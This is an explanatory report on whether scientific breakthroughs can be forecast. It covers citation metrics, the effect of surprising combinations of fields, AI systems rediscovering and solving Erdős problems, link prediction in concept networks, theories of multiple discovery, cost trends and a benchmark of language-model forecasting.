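But a low citation count does not always mean that a paper went unnoticed. The top 15 include Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen's 1935 paper on quantum mechanics, which "woke" in 1994 although physicists had debated it for decades, and Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on a statistical method, which woke in 2002, long after the method came into wide use. In such cases the score partly measures when people began citing the original paper.

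For forecasting, the larger difficulty is that a neglected paper that will later prove important looks the same as one that will stay forgotten. Van Raan (2015), in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, reports from earlier work that a deeply neglected paper's chance of being rediscovered drops quickly the longer it is neglected. A government that wanted to watch old papers would have millions to choose from, and most will never matter.

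### Do unusual combinations succeed?

Researchers can at least test whether papers that cross fields do better on average. In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013) examined which journals appear together in the reference lists of 17.9 million papers. They counted how often each pair of journals occurred, then shuffled the citations many times to estimate how often the pair would occur by chance. Each pair's z-score is the difference between these two frequencies, divided by the standard deviation across the shuffled versions. A positive score means the pair is more common than expected by chance, and a negative score means it is rarer.

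Each paper therefore has a list of z-scores. Uzzi and colleagues used the median to measure how conventional the paper was, and the 10th percentile to measure its most unusual pairings. They counted a paper as a "hit" if it was in the top 5 percent by citations eight years after publication.

| Typical pairings | Most unusual pairings | Hits per 100 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Highly conventional | Rarer than chance | 9.11 |
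| Highly conventional | Not rarer than chance | 5.82 |
| Less conventional | Rarer than chance | 5.33 |
| Less conventional | Not rarer than chance | 2.05 |

Papers that combined mostly familiar work with a small amount of something unexpected were the most likely to become hits. This pattern held across decades and in most branches of science, but it is a weak guide to individual papers. Even in this group, 91 of every 100 papers were not hits. The group made up only 6.7 percent of all papers and produced about 12 percent of the hits, so anyone who watched only those papers would have missed about 88 percent of the hits. Teams of three or more included unusual pairings in 49.7 percent of their papers, compared with 36.1 percent for single authors.

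*Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* (Shi and Evans, 2023) measures the surprise of a keyword combination against a forecast instead of against chance. Its model uses past papers to estimate each keyword's popularity and how strongly it belongs to each of a set of hidden topics. It predicts that popular keywords that share topics will appear together more often. For example, suppose there are two topics. If one keyword belongs to them in the proportions 0.9 and 0.1, and another in the proportions 0.8 and 0.2, their closeness is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If the second keyword's proportions were 0.1 and 0.9, their closeness would be 0.18. Multiplying the closeness by the keywords' popularity gives the expected number of papers that combine them, and the lower that number, the more surprising such a paper is.

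They measured surprise separately for a paper's contents (its keywords) and its contexts (the journals it cites), using nearly 20 million biomedical papers, about 540,000 physics papers and 6.5 million patents. In biomedicine, papers with the most surprising contents were about twice as likely as random papers to reach the top 10 percent by citations, and those with the most surprising contexts were four times as likely. Nearly half of the papers that were highly surprising in both ways reached the top 10 percent.

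Shi and Evans also looked at who wrote the surprising papers, comparing authors with varied careers, teams with varied members, and "expeditions", in which researchers publish for an audience far from their own field. Expeditions had the strongest link to success, and the most surprising ones were 3.5 times as likely as random papers to be hits. The link disappeared for patents, perhaps because inventors borrow from distant fields so often that this no longer distinguishes a good patent.

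Shi and Evans leave open whether expeditions into other fields, such as chemists publishing in economics journals, cause success. They could study only papers that had passed peer review, and an outsider's paper may need to be unusually good to get that far. They expect the benefit of surprise to depend on this filter, so someone judging raw proposals should expect far more failures among the surprising ones.

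### How much citations can prove

Across millions of papers, citations are good evidence that a kind of research tends to attract attention, but much weaker evidence that it is correct or useful. A paper that joins two fields can also collect citations from both, which would raise its count even if it were no better than other papers.

Citations often differ from other signs of a paper's value. Shi and Evans found that Nobel Prize papers had more surprising contents than average but less surprising contexts. They suggest that prize committees, which belong to a discipline, undervalue work that crosses its boundaries. Inventors also value different research than scientists do. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) calculated two beauty coefficients for each of about 853,000 papers, one from citations in papers and one from citations in patents, and found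 a correlation of 0.09, close to zero. A regulator worried about new products would therefore get a very different list of neglected research depending on whether it counted citations in papers or in patents.

### Language models and the Erdős problems

Language models have changed the search for related results because they can match ideas that share no keywords. The clearest evidence comes from mathematics. Paul Erdős left well over a thousand unsolved questions scattered through papers and letters, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects them on a website. The Decoder reported that "open" on that site means only that Bloom does not know of a solution.

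In October 2025 the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to look for existing solutions to the open Erdős problems. It found published solutions to ten problems that Sellke, who worked at OpenAI, described as "listed as open". Kevin Weil, the company's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, and Weil deleted the post.

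Finding the existing solutions was a real achievement, and some critics then went too far in dismissing it. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had simply scraped answers off the internet and passed them off as its own. The solution to Problem 515 was in a 1984 paper that proved something more general in different vocabulary and never mentioned Erdős. The solution to Problem 1043 was a side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and it relied on earlier work in German. Both are close to what Swanson called undiscovered public knowledge, and a keyword search would probably have missed them.

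In a larger study from January 2026, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran Google's Gemini on 700 problems labelled open. The AI filtered its own answers, and human experts then checked whether the remaining ones were correct and new. The team resolved 13 problems, 8 of them by finding solutions already in print, and concluded that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that 13 out of 700 is not a success rate for proofs, because it combines solving problems with finding existing solutions, and nobody had established that all 700 were unsolved.

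Feng and colleagues lowered the count of new solutions to five in February, after reclassifying one as an independent rediscovery, and by August Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) put it at four. On Christmas Day 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced an AI solution to Problem 333, but learned within hours that Erdős had published one himself in 1977. Problem 397 turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

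Feng and colleagues also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces a proof from its training data without identifying the source. This happened to the computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan. GPT-5 gave them an elegant proof for a problem about error-correcting codes, and they later found the same proof in a paper that Noga Alon had posted nearly three years earlier. GPT-5 had not cited the paper, but GPT-5 Pro found it when asked in a new query.

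Showing that a result is new is harder than showing that it is old. When Barreto and a friend, Liam Price, used AI to solve Erdős Problem 728 in January 2026, a volunteer with a record of finding forgotten solutions searched for an earlier one and found none. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) still cautions that nobody can rule one out.

AI systems have since done much more than retrieve existing work. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur among points on a plane. The model used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem, and within days mathematicians were using related techniques on other problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* records that in October OpenAI released more than 700 proofs, which solved many of the 68 Erdős problems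 Bloom had selected for a benchmark.

Mathematics suits this kind of search because experts, and often computers, can check a proposed proof without an experiment. In medicine, a model can now read both literatures and suggest a link between them in minutes, but researchers still have to recruit patients to test it. The fish-oil trial took 17 weeks to test one link, and it could not show why the treatment worked.

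## Can published research show which fields will combine next?

Swanson searched for one missing link at a time, whereas link prediction estimates which unconnected concepts across a whole field researchers will combine next. Unlike Swanson's search, it forecasts what researchers will study, whether or not the connection proves useful or true. These forecasts are much more accurate than guesses, but they work best for concepts that were already closely related.

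### Turning papers into a network

Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, set up a public test of the idea by forecasting AI research. They used software to pick out recurring phrases, such as "neural network" and "decision tree", from the titles and abstracts of 143,000 papers from 1992 to 2020. After discarding phrases that were not concepts, they had 64,719 left. They linked two concepts whenever both appeared in the title or abstract of the same paper and dated each link, which produced about 18 million links.

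The researchers then hid the latest years of data from the forecasting programs. In one version, each program received the network only up to 2018, along with a list of 10 million pairs of concepts that no paper had yet combined. It scored the pairs and ranked them from most to least likely to link by 2021. It could be trained on an earlier period, such as 2015 to 2018, whose outcome was already known. The researchers compared the ranking with the later papers to measure the forecast's accuracy. Only about 1 to 3 percent of the pairs in these tests went on to link.

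A link of this kind shows only that two concepts appear in the same abstract. They may do so because one improves the other, because the combination failed, or because the writer mentioned both in passing. The ten most connected concepts in the AI network include "real world", "experimental result" and "large scale", which are not research topics. Belikov (2025) avoids some of these problems by building a network only from relationships that an abstract states explicitly.

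### Scoring a pair

The simplest score uses popularity. It multiplies two concepts' degrees, meaning the number of links each has, and gives a rough forecast because well-connected concepts tend to gain more links. Another simple score counts the neighbours two concepts share, meaning the concepts already linked to both. This is close to Swanson's ranking by the number of B terms, and very broad terms distort it in the same way.

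The Adamic–Adar score, which Lada Adamic and Eytan Adar published in 2003, reduces this problem by giving popular neighbours less weight:

AA(u, v) = sum, over every shared neighbour w, of 1 / ln(degree of w)

Suppose two concepts share two neighbours, one with 10 links and the other with 1,000. The first adds 1/ln(10) = 0.434 to the pair's score and the second adds 1/ln(1,000) = 0.145, for a total of 0.579. The specialised neighbour counts three times as much as the popular one, which is a mild correction given that the popular one has a hundred times as many links. A pair with no shared neighbours scores zero, even if the combination might be promising.

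Krenn and colleagues compared ten methods, several of them entries in a 2021 competition. The best methods fed hand-designed measures of popularity and closeness into a machine-learning model, and they beat those that learned patterns from the raw network. Popularity alone predicted better than some of the machine-learning methods. Krenn and colleagues used a network partly because the language models of 2022 reasoned too poorly to extract ideas from papers. Today's models reason well enough to do this, and a forecaster can also ask one directly which fields will combine next.

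### What a high score on the test means

Most of these studies report their success as an AUC ("area under the curve"). The AUC is the probability that the forecast gave a higher score to a randomly chosen pair that later linked than to a randomly chosen pair that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect forecast gives 1.

Suppose a program scores five pairs. The two that later linked got 0.9 and 0.4, and the three that did not got 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The pair that linked has the higher score in five of the six possible comparisons between a pair that linked and one that did not, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. If the program flags every pair above a cutoff, lowering the cutoff catches more of the real links but also raises more false alarms. The curve in the name plots one rate against the other as the cutoff changes.

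The best AUC in the AI test rose from about 0.93 for pairs that at least one later paper combined to above 0.995 for pairs that at least three combined. Krenn and colleagues called this pattern almost deterministic and could not explain it, even after checking for errors such as duplicated papers.

The AUC doesn't depend on how rare the links are. That makes it convenient for comparing methods across different years, but it hides the main difficulty for anyone who has to act on the list, which is that false alarms can far outnumber real links when links are rare. Suppose 1,000 out of a million pairs will link, and a forecast catches 85 percent of them with a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. It finds 850 real links, but it also flags 10 percent of the other 999,000 pairs, which is 99,900 false alarms. Fewer than 1 in 100 flagged pairs are right. That is about eight times better than picking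 at random, but an expert who spent ten minutes on each would need roughly ten years of full-time work to check them all. If 2 percent of the pairs were going to link, as in the AI test, the same rates would make about 15 percent of the flagged pairs right.

In *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs*, Gu and Krenn (2024) built a network of 37,960 concepts from optics and quantum physics. One of their forecasts had an AUC of 0.94 and caught 83 percent of its targets at a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. The network had about 694 million unlinked pairs, so that rate would produce about 69 million false alarms if applied to all of them.

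In practice, nobody would read that far down the list. The pairs at the top of a good list do much better than average, and in Gu and Krenn's test the highest-ranked pairs later collected more than a thousand times as many citations as the average pair. But two forecasts with the same AUC can differ greatly in their first hundred picks, and a government office would only have time to examine those. The share of those picks that succeed would be a more useful measure for such an office.

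### The advantage of popular concepts

A program can also get a high AUC by learning little more than which concepts are popular. *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task* (Aiyappa, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines the standard test for link prediction, which compares real links with randomly chosen unlinked pairs. An item with 100 links is 100 times as likely to appear among the real links as an item with one, but no more likely to appear among the random pairs. So popularity alone separates the two groups fairly well.

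The researchers tested 26 methods on 90 networks of many sizes. One method scored each pair of items by multiplying the number of links each item had, ignoring everything else about the pair. Its average AUC was 0.83, which ranked 13th. When the researchers chose the unlinked pairs so that popular items were as common among them as among the linked pairs, the method's AUC fell to 0.54, barely better than guessing, and it ranked last. The corrected test also agreed better with the more realistic task of picking out likely links from the whole network.

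A topic's popularity helps predict new combinations because researchers try fashionable methods on many kinds of problems. But these predictions give regulators little warning, since officials can already guess that somebody will soon apply neural networks to a new problem. Gu and Krenn's model ranked "renewable energy" and "cancer cell" as the most promising of all 694 million pairs. They call this pair a very high-risk bet, and the model may simply have matched two heavily researched topics.

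### Do the tests measure new combinations?

Maillart, Chataing and colleagues (2026) report some of the highest scores in *Explainable Forecasting of Scientific Breakthroughs from Concept Network Dynamics*, a study partly funded by armasuisse, Switzerland's defence procurement agency. They used OpenAlex, an open database that labels papers with concepts from a fixed list. One model estimates whether two concepts will be linked one to five years later, and a second estimates the link's strength, measured by the number of papers per year that mention both. In their main test, on quantum computing, the typical error in estimated strength rose from 57 percent one year ahead to 82 percent five years ahead.

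They repeated the exercise in three more fields, holding back the outcomes for 2022 and 2023. The errors below are factors, so an error of 2 means that a typical forecast was about double or half the true strength.

| Field | Growth in papers per year | AUC at 1 year | AUC at 5 years | Error in strength at 1 year | Error in strength at 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum computing | 22.7% | 0.961 | 0.960 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
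| Robotics | 15.2% | 0.959 | 0.965 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Advanced materials | 11.3% | 0.959 | 0.954 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Neuro implants | 9.4% | 0.959 | 0.960 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The AUC barely changes over five years. The forecasts of link strength stay about as accurate in the two slower-growing fields but get worse in the two fastest-growing ones, where links can strengthen suddenly. A government would most want reliable forecasts in fast-growing fields.

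Maillart and colleagues also report that 80 to 85 percent of their main forecasts came within 10 percent of the true strength, compared with only 8 to 16 percent in the four-field test. Differences between the two samples could hardly explain such a large gap. The main test drew its cases at random from the same years as the training data, but the four-field test used later years, as a real forecaster would have to, so its lower figures are the safer guide.

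These AUCs are higher than the 0.93 for predicting which pairs in the AI network at least one later paper would combine, but the quantum computing task was probably easier. Krenn and colleagues scored only pairs that no paper had already combined. In the quantum computing study, the most useful predictor in five-year forecasts was whether the two concepts already had a link, so the test partly measures whether existing links last. That study also used a stricter rule for counting links. By 2023, two concepts needed at least seven joint papers in a year to count as linked, so a "new" link could be a combination that six papers had already made.

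A similar problem affects a test designed for links between disciplines. In *FOS*, Rezaee, Ziabakhsh and colleagues (2025) used OpenAlex to build a yearly network of 65,027 research fields in 19 broad domains, from 1827 to 2024. They trained six forecasting methods on data from 2002 to 2017 for the 3,238 fields under art and business, then tested them on data from 2022 to 2024. They compared each real link with one pair of fields that did not link that year, and used three ways of choosing that pair. One method simply memorises old links and predicts that they will recur.

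| Pairs compared with the real links | Best AUC | AUC from memorising old links |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Pairs that first linked at another time in the test years | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Pairs that had linked in the training years | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Only about 11 percent of the links in the test years were new, so predicting from past links alone worked well when the comparison pairs were random. The best AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.64 when the comparison pairs had also been linked before. Nobody has yet shown how well the methods work in the other 17 domains, which include biology and computer science.

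Rezaee and colleagues give five examples of 2025 papers that made a link their model had predicted. In two of them, the link joins "market intelligence" with "capital (architecture)", which means the top of a column, but one paper is about mergers in the US capital market and the other is about hotels in a "National Capital Region". A third example joins "fake news" with "studio", apparently because the researchers used a program called Label Studio. The model correctly predicted which labels would appear together, but the labels were wrong, so these links don't show that the fields combined. Rezaee and colleagues also mention that links can appear new when a field first gets its own label, even if researchers had been combining the same ideas for years.

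### A backtest in materials science

In an older study, *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019) attempted a more focused forecast. They looked for new thermoelectric materials, which turn differences in temperature into electricity. They used Word2vec, a program that represents each word as a list of numbers, in this case 200. The program processes a large body of text and adjusts the numbers until they help predict nearby words. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar lists, even if they never appear together.

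The researchers trained it on about 3.3 million abstracts, then ranked materials by how close each material's numbers were to those for "thermoelectric". They left out any material that had already appeared in an abstract with that word or a related term. One candidate scored well because abstracts described it with words such as "chalcogenide" and "band gap", which are also common in papers on thermoelectrics. Such words suggest a link between the material and thermoelectrics, as shared neighbours do in a network. In Berkeley Lab's announcement, the researcher Anubhav Jain said the method could find "things that people should study but haven't studied so far".

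For the backtest, they retrained the program 18 times, each time using only abstracts from before a cutoff year between 2001 and 2018. On average, the top 50 materials were eight times as likely as a random unstudied material to appear in thermoelectric research within five years. But a chemist could narrow the choice to materials with a band gap, an electronic property that researchers can calculate and that most thermoelectrics have. Compared with random materials that have a band gap, the top 50 were only three times as likely to appear.

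The top five in the list based on abstracts from before 2009 included a compound of copper, gallium and tellurium, which appeared in a paper in 2012 and became one of the best thermoelectrics known. Researchers suggested two others eight or nine years after they would first have entered the top five. The remaining two contain toxic or expensive elements, and nobody had studied them as thermoelectrics by 2019. Even a list of good candidates can therefore leave many years of uncertainty about when researchers will study them.

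Unlike the network studies, Tshitoyan and colleagues could check their picks against physical calculations as well as later papers. Their top ten candidates with available data had a calculated power factor, one measure of thermoelectric quality, 3.6 times that of the average candidate. This is evidence that the picks were good, not just that researchers were about to study them. But Tshitoyan and colleagues already knew which property they wanted and could search for materials related to that word, while someone trying to foresee a new kind of technology has no such word to start from.

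### Links that matter

Gu and Krenn also tried to forecast which new combinations would be important. They predicted which unlinked pairs of concepts would receive at least 100 citations within three years, again with an AUC above 0.9. However, a pair can't receive citations until someone has combined the two concepts, so a model could score well merely by predicting which pairs would be linked.

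Gu and Krenn tested for this by looking only at pairs that did link and measuring how well the model separated those with at least 100 citations from those with five or fewer. The AUC dropped to about 0.67 on the later years, which means that, given one pair of each kind, the model would rank the less cited one first about a third of the time. That is better than guessing, but it suggests that most of the original accuracy came from predicting links rather than their impact. They also found that accuracy declined as they looked further ahead without retraining their models.

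Maillart and colleagues say they forecast precursors, not breakthroughs. By "precursor" they mean a new or stronger link between concepts, rather than an earlier result or tool that a technology depends on. They consider such links necessary for a breakthrough, but many disappear, and the researchers left it to later work to test whether the predicted ones lead to highly cited or disruptive research. Until someone tests this, the high AUCs are evidence only of how well the method predicts which concepts will appear together.

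### Dense neighbourhoods and distant fields

In the quantum computing study, the Adamic–Adar score, which is based on the neighbours two concepts share, was the most important predictor of links one year ahead and remained important at five years. Maillart and colleagues conclude that combinations relevant to breakthroughs emerge in tightly connected parts of the network. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because they measured which links form, not which ones become breakthroughs. A score based on shared neighbours will also naturally succeed where concepts share many of them.

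Distant combinations are rare, so a model can rank them all near the bottom and still get an excellent AUC. But Uzzi, Shi and their colleagues found that surprising combinations are more likely than ordinary ones to become highly cited. Sorting a list by probability can therefore put the entries that would matter most near the bottom. It would probably have done this to the link between hot-spring bacteria and DNA copying. Krenn and colleagues also saw this problem and suggested searching separately for unusual pairs.

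Patents show a similar trade-off. Alstott, Triulzi and colleagues (2017), in *Inventors' explorations across technology domains*, followed 2.8 million inventors as they moved between 629 areas of technology. They measured how related two areas were by the share of years in which patents in one cited patents in the other more often than expected by chance. Inventors were 250 times as likely to enter an area with the highest score as one with the lowest. A model trained on patents up to 1980 could still predict moves made in 2010. Half the time, the area an inventor entered was in the top 2 percent of the model's list, roughly the first dozen.

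Inventors who moved into closely related areas went on to patent more there, but their patents drew fewer citations on average than those of inventors who made less predictable moves. Alstott and colleagues warn that selection may explain part of this citation difference, because inventors who patent in a distant area are probably unusually talented or well funded, and those who tried and failed do not appear in the data.

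Maillart and colleagues propose that experts should review the forecasts before anyone acts on them. Reviewers can inspect the model's measures to see whether a pair of concepts scored well because the two share a few specialised neighbours or because both are popular. They can then judge whether the pair reflects a new connection between fields or more activity within an established one, and whether it is practical. In this plan, officials would use the experts' priorities to decide on funding, recruitment and regulation.

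Expert review would catch errors such as the architectural capitals, and a government probably could not use these lists without it. But reviewers can only judge the pairs they receive. They cannot review a hundred thousand links, and a list of the hundred most probable would leave out the distant ones. A better list might reserve some places for improbable pairs that would have large consequences, although most of those would produce no results. Experts may also judge such pairs poorly, since research leaders showed less interest in proposed projects with partners from distant fields.

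Maillart and colleagues add that a documented process would make it harder for officials to claim afterwards that they could not have known. That is reasonable if the list was short and someone reviewed it. A list with more than a hundred false alarms for every real link would include many later developments, and finding one there would not show that anybody had been warned.

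## Can anyone say whether and when a particular advance will come?

A government cannot tell from a ranked list of combinations whether any one of them will lead to something important, or when. The philosopher Karl Popper held that nobody can predict future knowledge, while sociologists of science have argued since the 1920s that discoveries become nearly inevitable once their precursors exist. These views conflict less than they seem to, because Popper was concerned with what a discovery will contain and the sociologists with whether somebody will make it.

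### Predicting knowledge that nobody has yet

Popper argued against historicism, the belief that scholars can work out the future course of history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he reasoned that human history depends heavily on the growth of knowledge, and that no predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results. He concluded that no society can predict what it will know or what its history will be.

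Predicting a discovery in full means stating it, and a person who can state it and give good reasons for it has already made it. For example, a chemist who predicted every step of PCR in 1975 would have invented it that year.

Popper's argument rules out complete predictions of future knowledge, but not partial descriptions of what people will be able to do, and many useful forecasts are partial in this way. A biologist can safely predict that some team will work out the shape of a much-studied protein within a few years, without any idea what that shape is. Similarly, someone can forecast that laboratories will soon copy single genes in bulk without describing a method.

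He also explained why dates are so hard to give. Scientific predictions are usually conditional (if X happens, Y will follow). Astronomers can give an unconditional date for an eclipse only because the solar system is isolated and its motions repeat. Research is neither isolated nor repetitive, so a forecaster has much better reason to say "if laboratories can buy primers cheaply, more of them will try to copy DNA" than to name a year.

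### When several people find the same thing

Calculus, evolution by natural selection and the telephone were each conceived independently by at least two people. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 such cases and concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, whoever the inventor is. They also thought that nobody could know inventions in advance, so they would have agreed with much of what Popper later said.

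Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, described a second condition. Discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem. Merton had gone further in 1961, proposing that all discoveries are in principle multiples, as *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts. One piece of evidence was that other scientists repeated many discoveries by Henry Cavendish that remained unknown after his death. This stronger version is hard to test, because its defenders can always say that somebody else would eventually have made any discovery that was made only once.

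A list of famous coincidences also doesn't show how often independent discovery happens. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gathers several estimates. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63 percent said that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once, but their answers imply a risk of only about 2.5 percent for any one project. In a shared databank where structural biologists deposit nearly all their finished protein models before publishing, more than one team had worked independently on about 2.9 percent of proteins. At the US patent office, formal disputes over who had invented something first affected about 0.02 percent of patents.

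Clancy uses these figures to estimate how long the world might wait for an idea if its discoverer gave up. If the chance that somebody else publishes the idea is the same each year, p, then the chance that nobody does so in 20 years is (1 − p)²⁰. That is 54 percent if p is 3 percent, and 12 percent if p is 10 percent, the value Clancy uses to illustrate an important idea.

There is good evidence that promising ideas attract more people. The most popular group of related proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. But this only helps with discoveries whose importance people can see beforehand. Clancy suggests that a long delay is most likely for discoveries that look important only in retrospect, such as the bacterium from Yellowstone.

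This also explains why Clancy's low figures seem to contradict Lemley's *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, which cites surveys showing that two or more teams invented almost all significant new technologies at nearly the same time. The surveys cover technologies that turned out to be significant, and most patents and papers never become significant. Lemley adds that the exceptions often come from an accident or experimental error, which is close to how Mullis reached PCR.

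Even important problems can take a long time to solve. The precursors of the maser, the forerunner of the laser, existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them, according to a history cited by (Roughly) Daily. Isolation between researchers can also cause delays. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on one problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might know the answer. After the Cold War, he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems.

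A forecaster can have good reasons to expect a capability without knowing how it will work. Those reasons are strongest when the goal is clear, many groups are pursuing it and the precursors are available. The last condition is the hardest to check, because any list of precursors for something that does not yet exist is partly a guess. Even the engineers behind the Lance missile began development without much of the knowledge they needed.

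### How experts have done over decades

Experts have a mixed record of predicting particular advances, even though they know which goals people are pursuing and roughly what is missing. Their accuracy depends heavily on the subject. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel judge the list. Fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time, but about 80 percent of those in computing and communications had.

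In *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) scored 1990s forecasts of military technology in 2020 and rated their overall accuracy as quite high. Accuracy differed markedly between technologies that gather and process information and those that act physically on people or their surroundings.

The way the forecasts were scored limits what "quite high" can mean. A judge scoring a prose forecast, such as a claim that some kind of sensor will be in wide use, has to decide what counts as wide use. The assessment appeared two years before the target date of 2020, so the judges also had to estimate what would exist by then. Some forecasts were surely easier than others, and a high score means little unless it is compared with the score of a simple guess, such as that everything already in prototype will enter service.

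More importantly for governments, this kind of scoring can measure how many of the forecast technologies arrived, but not how many arrived that no one had forecast. An expert panel could get 90 percent of its forecasts right and still miss the most important development.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) found in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* that experts produced the highest share of forecasts that eventually came true, while quantitative methods were better at timing. Forecasts were about as likely to be too early as too late. A government might therefore ask experts which capabilities to expect and use trends, where they exist, to estimate the dates.

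### Trends that ignore the precursors

Two simple rules forecast the cost of a technology without asking how engineers will reduce it. Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aircraft production, relates cost to experience:

C = a × x⁻ᵇ

Here C is the cost of one unit, x is the number produced so far, and a and b are constants estimated from past data. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2⁻ᵇ. If b is 0.32, every doubling cuts the cost by about 20 percent. The generalised form of Moore's law, named after an observation about computer chips, uses time instead of x, so cost falls by the same percentage every year.

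In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested these and four other rules on 62 technologies. They fitted each rule to the earlier part of a technology's history and compared its forecasts with the later costs. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The two rules are hard to tell apart because production tended to grow exponentially. If production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent, the cost falls by about 11 percent every year.

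This is much better evidence than most expert forecasts, since anyone can repeat the test and the errors are given as numbers. But both rules require an existing product with a record of its costs, so neither could have been applied to PCR in 1975, when it did not yet exist. Technologies with long records are also mostly those that survived, so the 62 technologies may be more regular than a newly invented product would be.

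Popper would have called these trends rather than laws. A trend can stop when the conditions behind it change, and it needs an explanation of its own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he still accepted that observing trends can be useful. One useful trend to follow is the price of a precursor. Someone who saw synthetic DNA getting cheaper in the late 1970s could have estimated when ordinary laboratories would be able to afford it, without knowing what they would do with it.

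### What the yes-or-no questions measure

Language models can read far more of the literature than any panel of experts, and researchers have begun to test whether this lets the models forecast discoveries. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a test called CUSP from 4,760 scientific events between January 2024 and March 2026. Most of the events came from papers in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* or from widely read AI papers. The researchers wrote four kinds of question about the events and gave them to six models. The strongest model was GPT-5.4, whose training data runs to August 2025. The results below are for events after that month.

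| Task | GPT-5.4's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the method that worked from four options | 79.2% correct | 25% for guessing |
| Say whether the advance will occur by a given date | 49.1% correct | 50% for guessing |
| Propose a method without options | 5.0 out of 10 | Other models: 3.3 to 4.2 |
| Give the month in which it will appear | 9.5 months late on average | 15% of answers within three months |

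None of the six models got more than 53 percent of the yes-or-no questions right. Wu and colleagues point out that always answering "no" would have been right 57 percent of the time, because they took true claims from abstracts and altered many of them, making 57 percent of the total false. But the models' scores average the true and altered versions to cancel out a habit of saying yes or no. If the two count equally, always answering "no" would score only 50 percent, so it is fairer to say that the models did no better than guessing.

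One question asked whether, by December 2025, researchers would find drugs of a particular kind that made morphine and fentanyl relieve pain better in mice without worsening their effects on the heart and breathing. GPT-5.4 answered "no" because such a narrow finding was unlikely to appear by that date. That reasoning would be sensible for most narrow findings, but this one came from a published paper. The model then answered "yes" to an altered version, in which the drugs did not improve pain relief, and was wrong again. Answering both questions in such a pair correctly depends on identifying the exact result the paper reported, which a government would rarely need to know.

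GPT-5.4 also got only about 50 percent right on events from before its training cutoff, many of which its training data probably covered. Those questions should have been easier than ones about later events, so the yes-or-no score is weak evidence about whether the model can forecast that an advance will occur.

The questions are not impossible, though. Wu and colleagues gave people and GPT-4o, an older model, the same background material for 100 AI-related events. The people got 73 percent of the yes-or-no questions right, and GPT-4o got 52.5 percent. The people answered after many of the events had happened. They were told to skip any they recognised, but some may have half-remembered the results.

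### Choosing a method and naming a date

The model had a lot of help in reaching its impressive 79 percent for choosing the right method. The question writer, who knew the answer, described the problem, put the correct method on a list of four and told the model that one of them would succeed. Without the list, GPT-5.4's proposals scored 3.3 out of 10 for "alignment". Wu and colleagues interpret this as a weak match with the methods that succeeded, although their scoring rules define alignment as how well a proposal addresses the stated problem.

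Choosing between given options is still useful for a funder with more proposals than money, and training makes language models better at it. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, gave models two ideas and asked which had done better on a benchmark, a standard test of AI systems. A small model trained on such pairs was right 77.1 percent of the time, against 61.1 percent for GPT-5. Their main test used ideas from the same years as the training examples, so the result mostly shows good judgment about competing methods rather than foresight.

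The dates in CUSP may be late because the models are too cautious, as Wu and colleagues believe, but the selection of events would make even a perfect forecaster look late. If 100 advances were each equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years, the best single forecast for each would be five years. A researcher who checked after six months would find that about five had arrived, all more than four years earlier than forecast. The other 95 would not be in the test. CUSP likewise contains only events that had happened by March 2026.

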